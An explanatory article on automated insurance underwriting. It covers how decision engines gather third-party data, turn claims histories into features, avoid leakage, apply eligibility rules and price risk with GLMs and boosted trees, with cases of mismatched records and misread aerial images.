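# Automated insurance underwriting: how instant decisions are made, checked and corrected

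## Underwriting, binding and the decisions now left to software

Automated insurance underwriting is the use of software to decide whether an insurer will cover an applicant, on what terms and in which price class. Insurers use it mostly for common, fairly cheap policies: car and home insurance, life insurance for people who appear healthy, and cover for small businesses. When the process is fully automated, an applicant completes a web form, software accepts the risk and sets the premium, and cover begins almost at once, without any employee reading the application. Many products that insurers describe in similar words only gather and sort the information, and a person still makes the decision.

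The word "underwriting" comes from Lloyd's of London, the insurance market where backers of a sea voyage wrote their names under the details of the risk on a slip of paper. Each took a share of the risk in exchange for a premium (the price of the insurance). A modern underwriter does much the same on an insurer's behalf. *Insurance Underwriters*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' description of the occupation, lists duties that include analysing applications, deciding whether to offer insurance, setting the premium and the amount of cover, and reviewing recommendations from software that has already assessed the application.

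The judgement matters because the premiums of many customers pay for the losses of a few. An insurer that charges risky applicants the price meant for safe ones will lose money on them, and if it raises everyone's price to compensate, the safe customers can leave for a competitor.

### One shop, two routes

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop with two employees wants insurance for the stock, the fittings and any injury to a customer. In the manual process, the owner gives a broker an application stating the shop's address, turnover, building type and past losses. The broker sends an insurer the application and any supporting documents, together called a submission. Someone at the insurer then copies the details into the company's systems and asks for any missing information.

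Underwriting proper starts when an underwriter reads the file against the insurer's guide, the written rules on which risks the company wants. Here, the underwriter notices that the shop repairs electric bicycles and asks the broker where the batteries charge overnight. The insurer then calculates the premium from a base rate for that kind of shop, adjusted for the building, the location and the claims record, and the underwriter may adjust it further within the guide's limits. Finally, the insurer sends a quote with the price and terms, which might require the batteries to charge in a fireproof cabinet.

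The shop has no cover until the policy is bound. Binding puts the cover into effect and commits the insurer to it. Here it happens when the owner accepts the quote, the broker passes on the acceptance and the insurer confirms. If the shop burns down after the quote but before binding, the new policy pays nothing. The insurer may produce the contract documents, a step called policy issue, days later.

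The automatic route has the same steps. The owner or broker types the answers into a form, which goes to a decision engine (software that combines data, models and rules to accept, price, refer or decline an application). The engine looks up the address in outside records, applies the guide as a set of coded rules and calculates the premium. The quote appears on the screen, the owner pays, and the engine binds the policy and generates the documents. The process is called straight-through binding when no person reviews the application before the policy is bound. Claims of "millisecond" decisions usually refer only to the engine's calculation, which is a small part of this process.

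The two routes differ most in how they handle the batteries. The underwriter asked about them because something in the file looked odd. The engine can take them into account only if somebody had already put a question on the form or bought data that would reveal the repairs.

Either route can end in one of four ways:

- The insurer accepts the application at the ordinary price.
- It accepts at another price or on other terms, such as a higher premium, a lower limit or an exclusion for battery fires.
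- It refers the application, which means that the engine passes it to a human underwriter instead of deciding. On the manual route, a junior underwriter may pass it to a senior one.
- It declines.

Of these, only a referral brings a person into an automatic process. Automatic declines and automatic acceptances are both made without human review, though an applicant may have more reason to object to a decline.

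### Preparing a file is different from deciding it

An underwriting system is assisted if a person must act before the insurer is committed, and fully automatic otherwise. The amount of AI involved is a poor guide, because a very elaborate system can leave every decision to an underwriter, while a short list of fixed rules can bind policies without one.

Hiscox, a specialty insurer, uses AI to take over administrative work and give underwriters more data about each risk, but the underwriters still decide whether to accept it. "We're not automating the decision-making," Mike Maletsky, its vice president of underwriting transformation, told the trade reporter Davis (2026) in *AI speeds up underwriting, but the decision stays human*. Part of his reason is that personal insurance can follow largely templated rules, whereas specialty insurers assume that no two accounts are the same.

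CFC, which specialises in cyber and other unusual business risks, has automated far more of the work but also leaves the final decision to underwriters. In April 2026 CFC (2026) announced a pilot of Lane Assist, a system that reads a broker's email and builds a recommended quote in seconds. An underwriter reviews and approves every recommendation before anything goes out. Databricks' *Reinventing operational scale through agentic underwriting*, a conference summary on the data-software vendor's site, describes the design. CFC's team broke the underwriter's work into roughly a hundred small decisions and gave each to a specialised AI agent, a program that carries out a task and returns a recommendation with its evidence. The agents extract the data, configure the quote, draft its conditions and work out the tax. Underwriters negotiate the price, deal with the broker and answer for the final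 decision.

The conference summary gives an average of about 14 minutes from incoming email to quote, for a process that used to take days, and at least a tenfold reduction in the "cost to quote". O'Hanlon (2026), in *CFC's AI-augmented underwriting cuts costs tenfold*, described the result more broadly as tenfold cost savings from the system. The summary's figure covers only the expense of producing a quote. CFC also pays for claims, commissions and salaries, and a cheaper quote does not change most of these costs. CFC achieved the saving without removing the reviewer. In December 2026, Davis (2026), in *CFC transformation chief on making change work for brokers*, reported that every CFC quote still needs an underwriter.

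Zurich's figures are more numerous and easier to misread, because they measure time, volume and sales, which could all improve while an underwriter still reads every file. Its UK business built a workbench, a single screen on which underwriters handle commercial cases, and O'Hanlon (2026), in *Zurich cuts commercial underwriting time by 78% with AI*, reported that processing times fell by 78% in less than two years. In November, Hughes (2026), in *Zurich uses AI to boost submission capacity by 43%*, reported that Zurich could handle 43% more commercial submissions and had improved its conversion rates, the share of business quoted or submitted that ends in a sale, by 17%. Zurich now replies to brokers in hours instead of days, according to Hughes (2026), in *Zurich uses AI to cut broker response times from days to hours*. Zurich's own *Scaling AI with confidence* describes software that pulls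 information out of emails and feeds it into submission and pricing systems, with outputs meant to inform and support decisions.

FF News' *Zurich Scales Agentic AI to Five Countries in 90 Days* (2026) reports that a wider Zurich project raised "intake straight-through processing" from 10% to 95%. This figure covers only intake, where software from the firm Cytora turns a broker's documents into a structured file without manual handling. An outsider could mistake it for straight-through binding, but the underwriter's decision comes afterwards. In the same project, manual triage, the first sorting of submissions, fell from 75 minutes to 15. An underwriter who did nothing else for eight hours could triage six submissions at the old speed and 32 at the new one, while still looking at each case.

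Vendors' automation rates should be read the same way. In *From submission to decision* (Douglas, 2026), Peeyush Rai, founder of the software firm Weav.ai, cites an 85% improvement in automation. This refers to extracting and validating data and processing documents. A person handles the other 15%, where the software reports low confidence in a document or data point. An application whose documents have all passed may still be waiting for an underwriter's decision.

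### How far straight-through binding has gone

Personal motor and home insurance are the lines best suited to automated underwriting because the products are standard, the volumes are high, and the price depends mainly on a fairly small set of facts about the driver, the car or the house. The Bureau of Labor Statistics singles out motor insurance as a line where underwriters can rely on automated recommendations. Straight-through binding has therefore probably gone furthest in these lines, but insurers and regulators do not appear to publish the share of motor or home policies that bind without review, so its extent can only be inferred. The bureau counted 125,600 underwriting jobs in the United States in 2025 and projects a 4% fall by 2035, but these figures do not show how many underwriters review car insurance applications.

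Life insurance has much better statistics, but they cover accelerated underwriting, which is slightly different from automated underwriting. Traditional life underwriting uses a medical examination and blood and urine samples. Accelerated underwriting waives these for applicants who appear low-risk and relies instead on outside data and new modelling techniques, according to *Accelerated Underwriting*, a briefing from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. Late in 2025 the reinsurer Gen Re (2025) surveyed 30 US life insurers and found that an average of 59% of individual life applications qualify for an accelerated path. An underwriter still reads some of these applicants' files.

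Insurers have used the term "accelerated underwriting" loosely. Some mean a process without fluid samples and others mean straight-through processing of the application, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *What has accelerated underwriting done for life insurers?* The reinsurer Munich Re's *2024 AUW Survey Results* uses the first meaning, defining accelerated underwriting by the requirements that an insurer waives. Munich Re's late-2022 survey, reported in Seeman and Goehrke's *A Decade into Accelerated Underwriting* (2023), separated decisions with human review from those without it. The paper noted that the industry had no standard definition of a straight-through rate. A large proportion of accelerated decisions in that survey had some human involvement, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Accelerated underwriting*.

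That finding is four years old, and the share may have changed since, though it probably hasn't risen sharply. Munich Re's *U.S. accelerated underwriting trends*, drawn from the autumn 2024 survey, describes a market that is starting to stabilise. Change was slower than in earlier rounds, except for higher eligibility limits and more use of digital health data. In July 2026 a panel convened by the Society of Actuaries (2026) judged that AI was already producing value in life underwriting, but unevenly, depending on each insurer's data, workflow and staff. Regulators are starting to collect their own numbers, and the life insurance form in NAIC's *MCAS Blank Life 2026.0* (2025) has separate columns for accelerated and other underwriting. Even a complete return will count accelerated cases without showing how many cases nobody read.

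Gen Re's *U.S. Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey Summary* defines simplified issue policies as those that ask a few health questions, check some instantly available data and return an automatic approval or decline. It excludes them from its metrics, so the 59% leaves out the policies on which software most plainly decides alone. Many applicants for mainstream term life, which pays out if the insured person dies within a set number of years, skip the medical exam. A smaller but unknown number get a decision without a human underwriter.

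According to The Hartford's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, the company's ICON tool quotes over 75% of new small-business policies from admitted markets without human intervention. (Admitted insurers are licensed in the state and sell standard products there.) The Hartford's small-business customers generally have revenues under $50 million, and their average premium is below $5,000 per policy. The company describes its business with larger firms as "higher touch", with individual underwriting and pricing decisions.

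The 75% applies to quotes, which do not yet provide cover. Coverager's *Hartford adds buy button to small business flow* questioned whether the figure implied binding and described a test of the website. Some users could now go from quote to purchase in one step, where the process had often ended in a phone call or a handoff to another firm. For property and general liability insurance, roughly what the bicycle shop needs, the option to buy did not always appear. This was one trade publication's test of the direct website and did not cover sales through agents, but it shows that an automatic quote can still lead to a conversation with a person.

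All of these adoption figures are American. Based on them, automation appears furthest along in personal motor and home insurance and simplified issue life, followed by small commercial and mainstream term life, with large or specialty risks well behind. The figures are not enough to estimate the percentage of policies bound straight through in any of these lines.

### What insurers and applicants gain

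An underwriter's hour costs the same whether the customer pays $2,000 or $200,000, so on the smaller policy it can use up much of the margin. By reducing the cost of handling each policy, automation lets an insurer take small accounts it would otherwise ignore, or grow without hiring. CFC says it aims to triple revenue without increasing headcount.

Faster decisions also bring in sales. Applicants who face a long process may give up or go to another insurer, and brokers comparing several quotes do not always wait for the slowest. CFC says faster replies improve its conversion because it is often the first to answer, and The Hartford tells investors that automated quoting gives it a competitive advantage by shortening the time to issue. In Gen Re's survey, 52% of life insurers named faster issue as a top goal of accelerated underwriting and 41% named higher sales. Most said they were meeting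 their goals. Rupe's *Accelerated Underwriting Leaps Forward Since 2017* cites an older survey by the trade research group LIMRA, which found that in 2019 the average decision took 27 days by traditional underwriting and still took nine by accelerated or automated routes.

The number of abandoned applications this prevents is harder to estimate. About 74% of the life applications in Gen Re's survey ended in a placed policy, meaning one the customer took up. The remaining quarter combines people who lost patience, people the insurer declined and people who disliked the price. A faster engine helps only the first group.

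Insurers cite consistency more readily than any other benefit of automated underwriting, but they document it the least. Two underwriters may treat the same bicycle shop differently, and one underwriter may treat it differently from one day to the next. An engine running the same rules on the same data will give the same answer each time, and it can record how it reached that answer. It will also apply a mistaken rule to every applicant who fits it.

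Applicants get cover quickly, fill in fewer forms and, in life insurance, need no blood test. Prices could also fall if competition forces insurers to pass on their savings, but the savings reported by Zurich and CFC are not cuts in premiums.

Much of the best recent evidence for these gains comes from insurers that kept the underwriter. CFC cut its quoting time from days to 14 minutes with a person approving each quote. Removing that person could save at most the remaining minutes, the person's salary, and the wait when a broker writes at midnight. That is little to gain from giving up the review of a cyber policy for a complicated business, but it may determine whether an insurer can sell a policy for a few hundred dollars to a customer who wants to buy it on a phone before driving a car home.

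## Gathering data and turning it into model inputs

A driver buying car insurance on a phone may answer a dozen questions, but the price also depends on third-party data, which is information about the applicant or property that comes from someone other than the applicant or the insurer. The decision engine has to request this data, check that it belongs to the right person or building, and convert it to features, the values that a model takes as inputs. Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch later because the model uses only those values.

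### From the form to a stored record

The process starts with the applicant's answers. The form limits most of them to a date, a number or a choice from a list, so the software can use them without having to interpret them. The answers also supply the identifiers for every later search: name, date of birth, address, driving licence number and vehicle identification number.

Software next has to work out which entries in a claims database belong to the applicant. It compares identifiers such as names and licence numbers and scores how well they agree, with a licence number counting for far more than a common surname. Somebody has to set the score that counts as a match. Lowering it finds more of the applicant's own records from before a marriage or a move, but also lets in more strangers' records. For a house, the software converts the typed address into a standard form, then into map coordinates,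 then into the outline of a building. If the coordinates are a few metres off, it can select the neighbour's building instead.

The engine then sends its requests, usually to several suppliers at once. A supplier may return a record, confirm that it searched and found nothing, or fail to give a usable answer in time. The software must distinguish a search that found nothing from a failure to answer.

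The software then validates the data by rejecting impossible values, such as a loss dated after the request, and comparing the sources with one another. If the applicant reported no accidents and the claims database lists two, the insurer's rules determine whether the engine asks the applicant another question, changes the price or refers the application to an underwriter.

Finally, the engine stores a snapshot, which is an unaltered copy of each reply with its date and supplier. Suppliers revise their records, so the same request may return different data a month later, and without the copy nobody could reconstruct the decision. The Tennessee Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Use of Aerial Imagery by Insurers* (2026) applies the state's ordinary recordkeeping rules to aerial photographs and gives homeowners who complain the right to see the evidence. In *Insurance AI's Next Test* (Blosfield,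 2026), Chris Newman, head of the insurance data company ACORD Solutions Group, says insurers need to know where their data originated and whether the sources are verified before they give AI a larger role.

### What the outside sources contain and miss

Motor insurers rely mainly on claims and driving histories. C.L.U.E., a LexisNexis database, holds up to seven years of motor and property claims, according to the CFPB's *List of Consumer Reporting Companies* (2025). The CFPB is the US consumer finance regulator, and its list relies on the companies' own descriptions. The Consumer Federation of America (2017) reports that each claim has a date, a type of loss, the amounts paid and a field for who was at fault. Other companies sell records of traffic violations, which they collect from government agencies and public sources. A crash that two drivers settled privately may appear in neither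 kind of record, but an insurance analyst told the television station KSL that just asking an insurer about a possible claim can create an entry.

Credit-based insurance scores use a person's borrowing and repayment history to predict insurance losses. They draw on much of the same data as ordinary credit scores, according to a sponsored article in Insurance Journal (2021) from TransUnion, which sells credit-based insurance scores. People who have borrowed little may have no usable credit file. The scores include no information about how someone drives or looks after a house. Regulators also ask whether the scores act as a proxy for race.

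Vehicle telematics measures driving directly, through a phone or the car itself. Arity, a company owned by the insurer Allstate, records mileage, speeding, braking, night driving and phone use. According to the CFPB, Arity has files only on people who opted to share their driving data, so most of what an insurer learns this way is about volunteers. A phone can also record someone else's driving when its owner is a passenger.

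Property records list building permits and past sales, and aerial images show the roof and yard. Neither would show that a bicycle shop charges batteries overnight. Even the roof can be hard to judge from above. In the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Shapiro Administration Urges Insurers to Properly Use Aerial Imagery and Verify Damages*, the state's insurance commissioner complained that some images used in adverse decisions "barely identify the structure of the home". Amy Bach, of the consumer group United Policyholders, told NerdWallet that insurers had mistaken skylights for roofing material.

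A person or a program must label an image before it becomes a model input, and the label can be wrong even when the photograph shows the right house. Liberty Mutual declined to renew Karen and Tony Hoover's policy in San Francisco, citing moss, mildew, algae and mould on the roof. A roofing inspector found none. The company reissued the policy within an hour of follow-up questions from a television station, according to United Policyholders' *'Mold, algae'*.

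For the *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report*, Klein and Li (2023) surveyed 24 life insurers about the tools they used to choose a risk class. Of these insurers, 92% reported using motor vehicle records, 88% prescription histories and 67% MIB, a company that collects information on medical conditions and dangerous hobbies and passes it to insurers with the applicant's authorisation. Klein and Li work for Milliman, which sells prescription histories. A prescription history cannot reveal an illness that no doctor has diagnosed, and MIB generally has no file on someone who has never applied for individual life or health cover through an insurer that uses it.

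Electronic health records, which doctors and hospitals keep, fill some of these gaps. They reveal undisclosed medical history and substance use more often than insurance laboratory tests do, according to Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting*. Laboratory tests are better at finding smokers, because they detect cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, while many doctors do not record tobacco use.

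Availability is the larger problem. In a press release carried by TMCnet (2024), the record supplier Clareto said its connections covered more than 70% of the US population, but a connection does not guarantee a usable record. Munich Re's *EHRs in Focus* lists hit rates (how often a search returns a record), completeness and turnaround time as areas for improvement. The older alternative is to wait for a statement from the applicant's doctor, which can stretch underwriting from a few days to a few months, according to Munich Re's follow-up to its research on these records.

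### The Munich Re health-record study

Munich Re's research is the most detailed evidence on what adding one data source changes. The company examined over 800 past life insurance files from several insurers. Its *EHR Retro Study* covers the 525 that went through accelerated underwriting, with no laboratory tests or doctor's statement. Underwriters assessed each file twice, first with the applicant's answers, an MIB check, and prescription or medical claims histories, and then with the electronic health record as well.

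When underwriters had the health record, the share of cases they could decide without asking for more evidence rose from 68% to 79%. Munich Re presents using the record as a way to raise instant decision rates. It may well be, but people made all the decisions in the study, without an automated engine.

The records settled 19% of all cases, which had previously been undecided, and raised new doubts about another 8% that had seemed settled, for a net gain of 11 points. Munich Re's summary of the study describes that 8%, and a further 4% that became declines, as cases that would previously have received an offer. More decisions did not mean more acceptances. The 102 newly decided cases included an unusually high proportion of declines and postponements, and their expected mortality averaged about twice the standard level.

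The health record changed the outcome in 61 of the 311 cases that the underwriters could decide both times. The most common reason was build or weight, followed by medical history, including substance use and cancer. Tobacco was another reason.

Munich Re estimated that average expected mortality was 35% higher once the health records were available. It valued the resulting saving at $971 on an average policy, compared with $55 for the records. The 35% probably overstates the harm from wrong acceptances, because the two averages cover different groups. Each includes only the cases that underwriters could decide at that stage, so the 102 high-mortality cases that were decided only with the records are missing from the first average. Without the records, an insurer would have investigated those people further rather than insuring them at the wrong price.

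The sample also contains only applicants for whom a search found a health record. If searches succeeded for seven in ten applicants and the decision rate for the rest stayed at 68%, the overall rate would be about 76%.

Munich Re has a commercial interest in the result. It owns Clareto, which supplied the records and set the prices in the cost calculation, and it sells insurers a tool for using those records. But as a reinsurer it also pays part of the claims when an insurer misjudges a risk, so it has a reason to want an accurate answer. The finding that health records expose some bad acceptances is believable on these numbers, but an insurer would need its own trial to know how many it would find.

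### Turning a claims history into features

Most pricing models need the same set of inputs for every applicant, and claims histories vary in length. Programmers therefore write code that turns each history into a fixed list of features. Suppose a driver applies on 1 June 2025 with this record:

| Date of loss | Type | Paid so far | Driver at fault? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 June 2022 | Collision | $4,200 | Yes |
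| 3 March 2024 | Hail | $1,900 | No |
| 20 January 2025 | Collision | $0 | Undecided |

Three features could be:

- At-fault accidents in the last three years: 1. The 2022 collision falls inside the period by nine days, and nobody has yet settled who caused the 2025 one.
- Full months since the most recent loss: 4.
- Total paid in the last five years: $6,100.

If the driver had applied two weeks later, the first feature would have been 0. The insurer also had to choose whether to count an undecided accident and whether to include hail in the total.

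The features leave out how the losses happened. Andrew Petrazzuoli, a San Francisco homeowner, told ABC7 News that Farmers Insurance dropped him over two claims, one of them for a leak from a neighbour's bathroom into his bedroom. A simple count of claims does not distinguish that leak from one in his own pipes. In Maine, an insurer needs a good-faith reason related to the property's insurability to refuse renewal, and a count has not always been enough to meet that standard. Maine Bureau of Insurance's *Paul and Jeanne Klainer v. Patriot Insurance Company* (2025) records a ruling for homeowners with three water losses in three years. Maine Bureau of Insurance's *Henry and Carolyn DuBois v. Amica Mutual Insurance Company* (2026) had the same outcome after three unrelated losses in two years.

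### Information from the future, and code written twice

Analysts train a model on past applications whose results they now know, but records added after an application was priced can make the model's test results misleading. Suppose that in September 2025 the insurer finds the driver at fault for the January collision and pays $3,100. An analyst who downloads the claims history in 2026 will count two at-fault accidents and $9,200 in payments, but the engine that priced the policy in June 2025 could have used only one at-fault accident and $6,100.

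A worse version of this mistake is to count back three years from the download date instead of the application date. The feature then includes accidents under the new policy, which are what the model is supposed to predict. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 past applicants had an at-fault accident in their first year of cover. With this error, the feature counts those accidents for all 100, so the model identifies them easily in testing. A new applicant's first year hasn't happened yet, so the model loses this accuracy as soon as it goes live.

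Data scientists call this leakage. Signs of it include a sudden jump in test accuracy and a single feature that accounts for nearly all of the model's predictive power. Analysts can prevent it by building each training example from the snapshot stored when the insurer made the decision. Where no snapshot exists, they can remove everything *recorded* after the decision date. Filtering by date of loss is not enough, because the January collision happened before the application but its details changed afterwards.

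Errors can also arise when data scientists write the feature code for training and engineers rewrite it for the live engine. For example, the training code might compare full dates, while the live code subtracts the accident year from the current year and counts the accident only if the difference is below three. The live code then leaves out the 2022 collision, because 2025 minus 2022 is three. The driver has one at-fault accident in training but none in live use, and gets a price meant for someone with a cleaner record. Neither program crashes, so the mismatch can go unnoticed. Insurers can prevent it by using the same code in both places, or detect it by running both versions on the same snapshots and investigating every difference.

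Faulty live code can also affect companies that buy its output. Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, put "test code" into a live scoring server and sold inaccurate scores and credit attributes, according to CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*. The errors affected the scores of several hundred thousand people, the CFPB announced, and its *Consent Order* (2025) describes the buyers as lenders and others. An insurer that buys such attributes also gets any errors introduced by the supplier's code, and it cannot find them by comparing its own two versions of the code.

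### Four faults in the data and their signs

**A record can be matched to the wrong person or house.** When Andy Petersen of Utah shopped for cheaper insurance, the quotes were far higher than what he was already paying, and one company refused to offer him home insurance. The claims history it sent him listed claims on cars he had never driven and homes he had never lived in, according to KSL's *Little-known insurance report error can cost you thousands in higher premiums*. Petersen suspects there is another Andrew Petersen.

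In a Texas lawsuit alleging a similar mix-up, Jeffrey Scott Brown says that Progressive quoted him $1,618, then raised the quote to $6,613 after obtaining his LexisNexis report. The report allegedly included two claims belonging to a Jeffrey Wayne Brown, with a different driving licence number and a pickup truck that the plaintiff did not own, according to Romero in *Texas man sues LexisNexis, GEICO after data mix-up spikes premium*. No court had ruled on these allegations when Romero wrote. In a 2026 suit, a Connecticut woman makes a comparable claim about years of higher premiums, Romero reports in *Progressive, Erie face lawsuit over allegedly botched C.L.U.E. data dispute*.

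In cases like Brown's, the reply contains a middle name, licence number or vehicle that conflicts with the application. An engine can check for such conflicts before it uses the record and refer the application if it finds one. Consumers can also dispute the entry, but usually only after it has affected a quote.

Buildings get mixed up as well. Sarah Burdick, a homeowner in Santa Cruz, received a nonrenewal notice with a photograph of her neighbour's roof, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Roof wars*. The Maine Bureau of Insurance's *Use of Aerial Imagery by Homeowners Insurers* reports complaints about images of the wrong structure or property. These cases concern existing policies and may not have been decided automatically. Liberty Mutual, the insurer in many of the newspaper's other examples, said a person reviews each case. Insurers can also use the same photographs to underwrite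 new customers.

The data an insurer receives about a house may be out of date. In Sonoma County, AAA dropped Susan Gadoua's home insurance, mainly because images showed cardboard in her yard. The images were two years old and she had since cleared the cardboard, ABC7 News reported. She disputed the decision and got her cover back. Maine's regulator has received complaints about images more than 18 months old, and Kentucky now expects images to have a date stamp from the last twelve months, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Kentucky bulletin regarding satellite and aerial imagery for nonrenewal cancellation and denials* (2026).

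The engine can detect this fault only if it stores the date of the observation as well as the date of the request. Warning signs include a missing observation date, a building permit issued after the photograph was taken, and repeated successful challenges by customers to images from the same batch.

A missing value in an applicant's data can mean either zero or unknown. If a claims database finds nothing under the applicant's name, the person has most likely never claimed, and zero is a reasonable value. If the request failed, or the matching software missed the applicant's file, the number of claims is unknown. Code that fills every blank with zero gives the applicant a perfect claims record in either case. With telematics, a blank usually means that the driver never agreed to share data, so entering zero for hard braking would wrongly suggest careful driving.

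When failed lookups are recorded as zeros, the share of zeros usually jumps, often on the day of a supplier's outage or a software release. A slower sign is that applicants recorded as having "no claims" start to claim more often than such applicants used to. Storing a separate value for "searched and found nothing" keeps these cases distinct from failed lookups, as long as the code that computes the features preserves it.

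A supplier might change what a field means. A switch from dollars to cents is easy to spot because the values become absurd, but if the supplier starts counting glass damage as a claim, the new data can pass every validation check.

During the pandemic, Congress temporarily stopped the reporting of some negative credit information through the CARES Act, a 2020 relief law. A file without late payments had usually meant that the borrower was paying on time, but now it could also mean that the lender had agreed to wait. In April 2021 the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2021) argued that credit histories had become inaccurate for some consumers, making their scores unreliable. The state's commissioner, Mike Kreidler, temporarily banned the use of credit scores in insurance. In his order, he also predicted many negative corrections once the protections ended, according to a letter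 by Milliman (2021).

TransUnion disagreed, reporting that insurance scores had stayed stable and predictive, though it had a commercial interest in the scores. In July 2022 a judge ruled that the ban exceeded Kreidler's authority but was not arbitrary, according to the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Kreidler acted in good faith, followed steps, but exceeds authority on credit* (2022). Neither TransUnion's report nor the ruling settles whether the scores still predicted claims as well as before. An insurer could test that by comparing customers who had the same score before and after the change, but it would have to wait for their claims. A shift in scores when the mix of applicants has stayed the same is an earlier sign that their predictive value may have changed.

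## Scoring an application and deciding to accept, refer or decline

Once the features are ready, a decision engine usually follows a fixed order of steps. Eligibility rules stop applications that the insurer does not want to accept automatically. Risk models estimate how often the remaining applicants will claim and how much the claims will cost, and a rating calculation turns those estimates into a price. Referral rules then pick out the cases an underwriter should see, and the engine accepts, refers or declines each application.

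### Why rules come before scores

Singh and Bhowmick (2026), in *Governing the Edge*, built a prototype underwriting system for commercial property and motor insurance. Six of its ten rules are hard stops, such as a fleet of more than 20 vehicles or a driver with two or more major violations in three years. Any one of these sends the application to a person, whatever the system's confidence score. The other four are warnings, which only lower that score, and an application scoring below 0.80 also goes to a person. In one test, the applicant was a courier firm with three vans, whose main driver had a drink-driving offence, a reckless-driving offence and an at-fault accident. The driver rule stopped the application before the pricing step ran, so the system produced no price that someone could offer by mistake.

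The prototype was tested on only 20 invented applications, with stand-ins for the outside databases. It applied every hard stop correctly but reached the right decision in 70% of cases, and most of its errors involved judgement.

Insurers keep hard rules separate from the statistical score because a score adds up evidence, and enough good evidence can outweigh one very bad fact. A long, clean credit history might offset a revoked licence. Some rules also cover risks that insurers cannot estimate from claims data. An insurer that has never covered timber-framed buildings above three storeys has no claims from them, and it may refuse them because of a limit in its reinsurance contract. Rules are also quicker to change. A manager can add a rule within minutes to stop new home policies in the path of a wildfire, whereas retraining a model takes far longer and may change prices for people nowhere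 near the fire.

Rules handle gradual differences poorly. The driver in the earlier example had a collision that fell inside the three-year window by nine days. A rule declining anyone with an accident in that window would decline this driver now but not two weeks later, while a score can give an old accident less weight than a recent one.

Applying a rule also requires the right facts. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guide that accepts a speciality grocer only if the grocery area is below 5,000 square feet. A shop that leases 12,000 square feet and uses half of it for groceries fails the rule, although the form does not state the 6,000 figure. If neither the application nor outside data provides the floor area, the engine should refer the case. Richardson and colleagues use language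 models to find such facts in free text, and consider a rules engine well suited to applying known logic to them.

In accelerated life underwriting, the eligibility rules mostly limit age and the amount of cover. *Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey* (Klein and Rudolph, 2019) covered 28 life insurers and found that the most common limits were ages 18 to 60 and cover of $100,000 to $1 million, though Munich Re has since reported higher limits. Thirteen of the 28 insurers used one algorithm to decide who could skip the medical tests and another to choose the risk class, 14 used a single algorithm for both, and one had extra algorithms just for ruling applicants out. Of the insurers that described their tools, 18 out of 26 used credit data to decide who could skip the tests, but only 9 out of 24 used it to choose the risk class.

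### How a model becomes a list of price factors

Property and motor insurers usually estimate how often a policyholder will claim in a year (frequency) and what an average claim will cost (severity). They multiply the two to get the expected annual cost of claims. A driver who averages 0.1 claims a year at $4,000 each costs the insurer an average of $400 a year.

The usual tool for both estimates is the generalized linear model, or GLM, which still predominates in pricing according to Deprez, Verbeke and Verdonck (2026), in *Is TabPFN the Silver Bullet for Insurance Pricing?* A GLM gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted features. A link function then connects the sum to the quantity the insurer wants to predict. With a log link, the sum is the natural logarithm of the prediction:

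ln(prediction) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Taking the exponential of both sides turns the addition into multiplication:

prediction = e^b₀ × e^(b₁x₁) × e^(b₂x₂) × e^(b₃x₃)

If each x is 1 when a description fits the applicant and 0 when it does not, each weight becomes a price factor. Suppose the base premium is $600, and the factors are 1.20 for a driver under 25, 0.90 for a car kept in a garage and 1.10 for one at-fault accident. A driver who fits all three descriptions pays:

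600 × 1.20 × 0.90 × 1.10 = $712.80

The model does the same calculation as a sum, 6.397 + 0.182 − 0.105 + 0.095 = 6.569, and then takes the exponential of 6.569, which is about 712.80. A description that does not apply multiplies the price by e⁰, which is 1, so it does not change the price.

Frequency and severity factors also multiply together. If young drivers claim 1.25 times as often as others and their claims cost 0.96 times as much, their combined factor is 1.20. The $600 here already includes the insurer's expenses, tax and profit. To account for policy length, the model multiplies the yearly claim rate by the time insured (Richman, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*), so six months of cover has half the expected claims of a full year.

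The result is a table of factors that anyone can check with a calculator. But the factor for young drivers stays at 1.20 whatever they drive, unless an analyst adds a separate factor for a particular combination of driver age and vehicle. Henckaerts, Côté and colleagues (2019) found in *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* that a more powerful engine raised claim frequency most steeply among young drivers in a Belgian motor portfolio. Their GLM included that combination, but only after an exhaustive search for effects to include.

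### What boosted trees add

Boosted trees can find such combinations without an analyst naming them. A decision tree sorts policyholders by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver is under 25 and whether the engine is above a certain power, and makes the same prediction for everyone who ends up in the same group. A single tree is easy to read but crude. Boosting combines many small ones:

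1. Predict the average claim rate for everybody.
2. Compare the predictions with the actual claims, and fit a small tree that finds the groups with the largest errors.
3. Move each group's prediction a small part of the way towards its actual claims.
4. Fit another tree to the errors that remain, and continue until the predictions stop improving for policyholders left out of the training data.

Each tree changes the prediction very little. If a tree finds a group that claims 50% more often than predicted, a typical learning rate of 0.01 raises that group's prediction by about 0.4%, since the model works on the logarithmic scale, like the GLM. The best frequency models that Henckaerts and colleagues found used 1,400 to 2,700 trees, each three to five questions deep.

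Those models predicted claim frequency better than the GLM in all six of their tests. No model was clearly best at predicting severity, probably because only policyholders who claim provide data and the cost of a claim is harder to predict. Deprez and colleagues later found that the GLM predicted frequency better than XGBoost, a popular boosting program, on the same Belgian portfolio and on a larger French one. But they did not tune XGBoost to the data, and they gave it 500 trees at the learning rate for which Henckaerts and colleagues had needed at least 1,400. Training probably stopped too early, so the result is weak evidence against boosting, though it shows that an insurer can switch to the newer method and get worse predictions.

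Even a well-tuned model may be hard to justify to regulators and applicants. Many US states require insurers to file their rates, and a regulator can read a page of factors far more easily than 2,000 trees. Richman reports that regulators are scrutinizing complex pricing models more closely. Insurers may also have to explain a price or a refusal to the applicant, and a boosted model has no single factor for age to quote. Trees can also produce results that are hard to defend. In Henckaerts and colleagues' single-tree model, a worse claims record lowered the predicted risk for some policyholders. Actuaries can prevent this by constraining the model so that the predicted risk never falls as the claims record gets worse.

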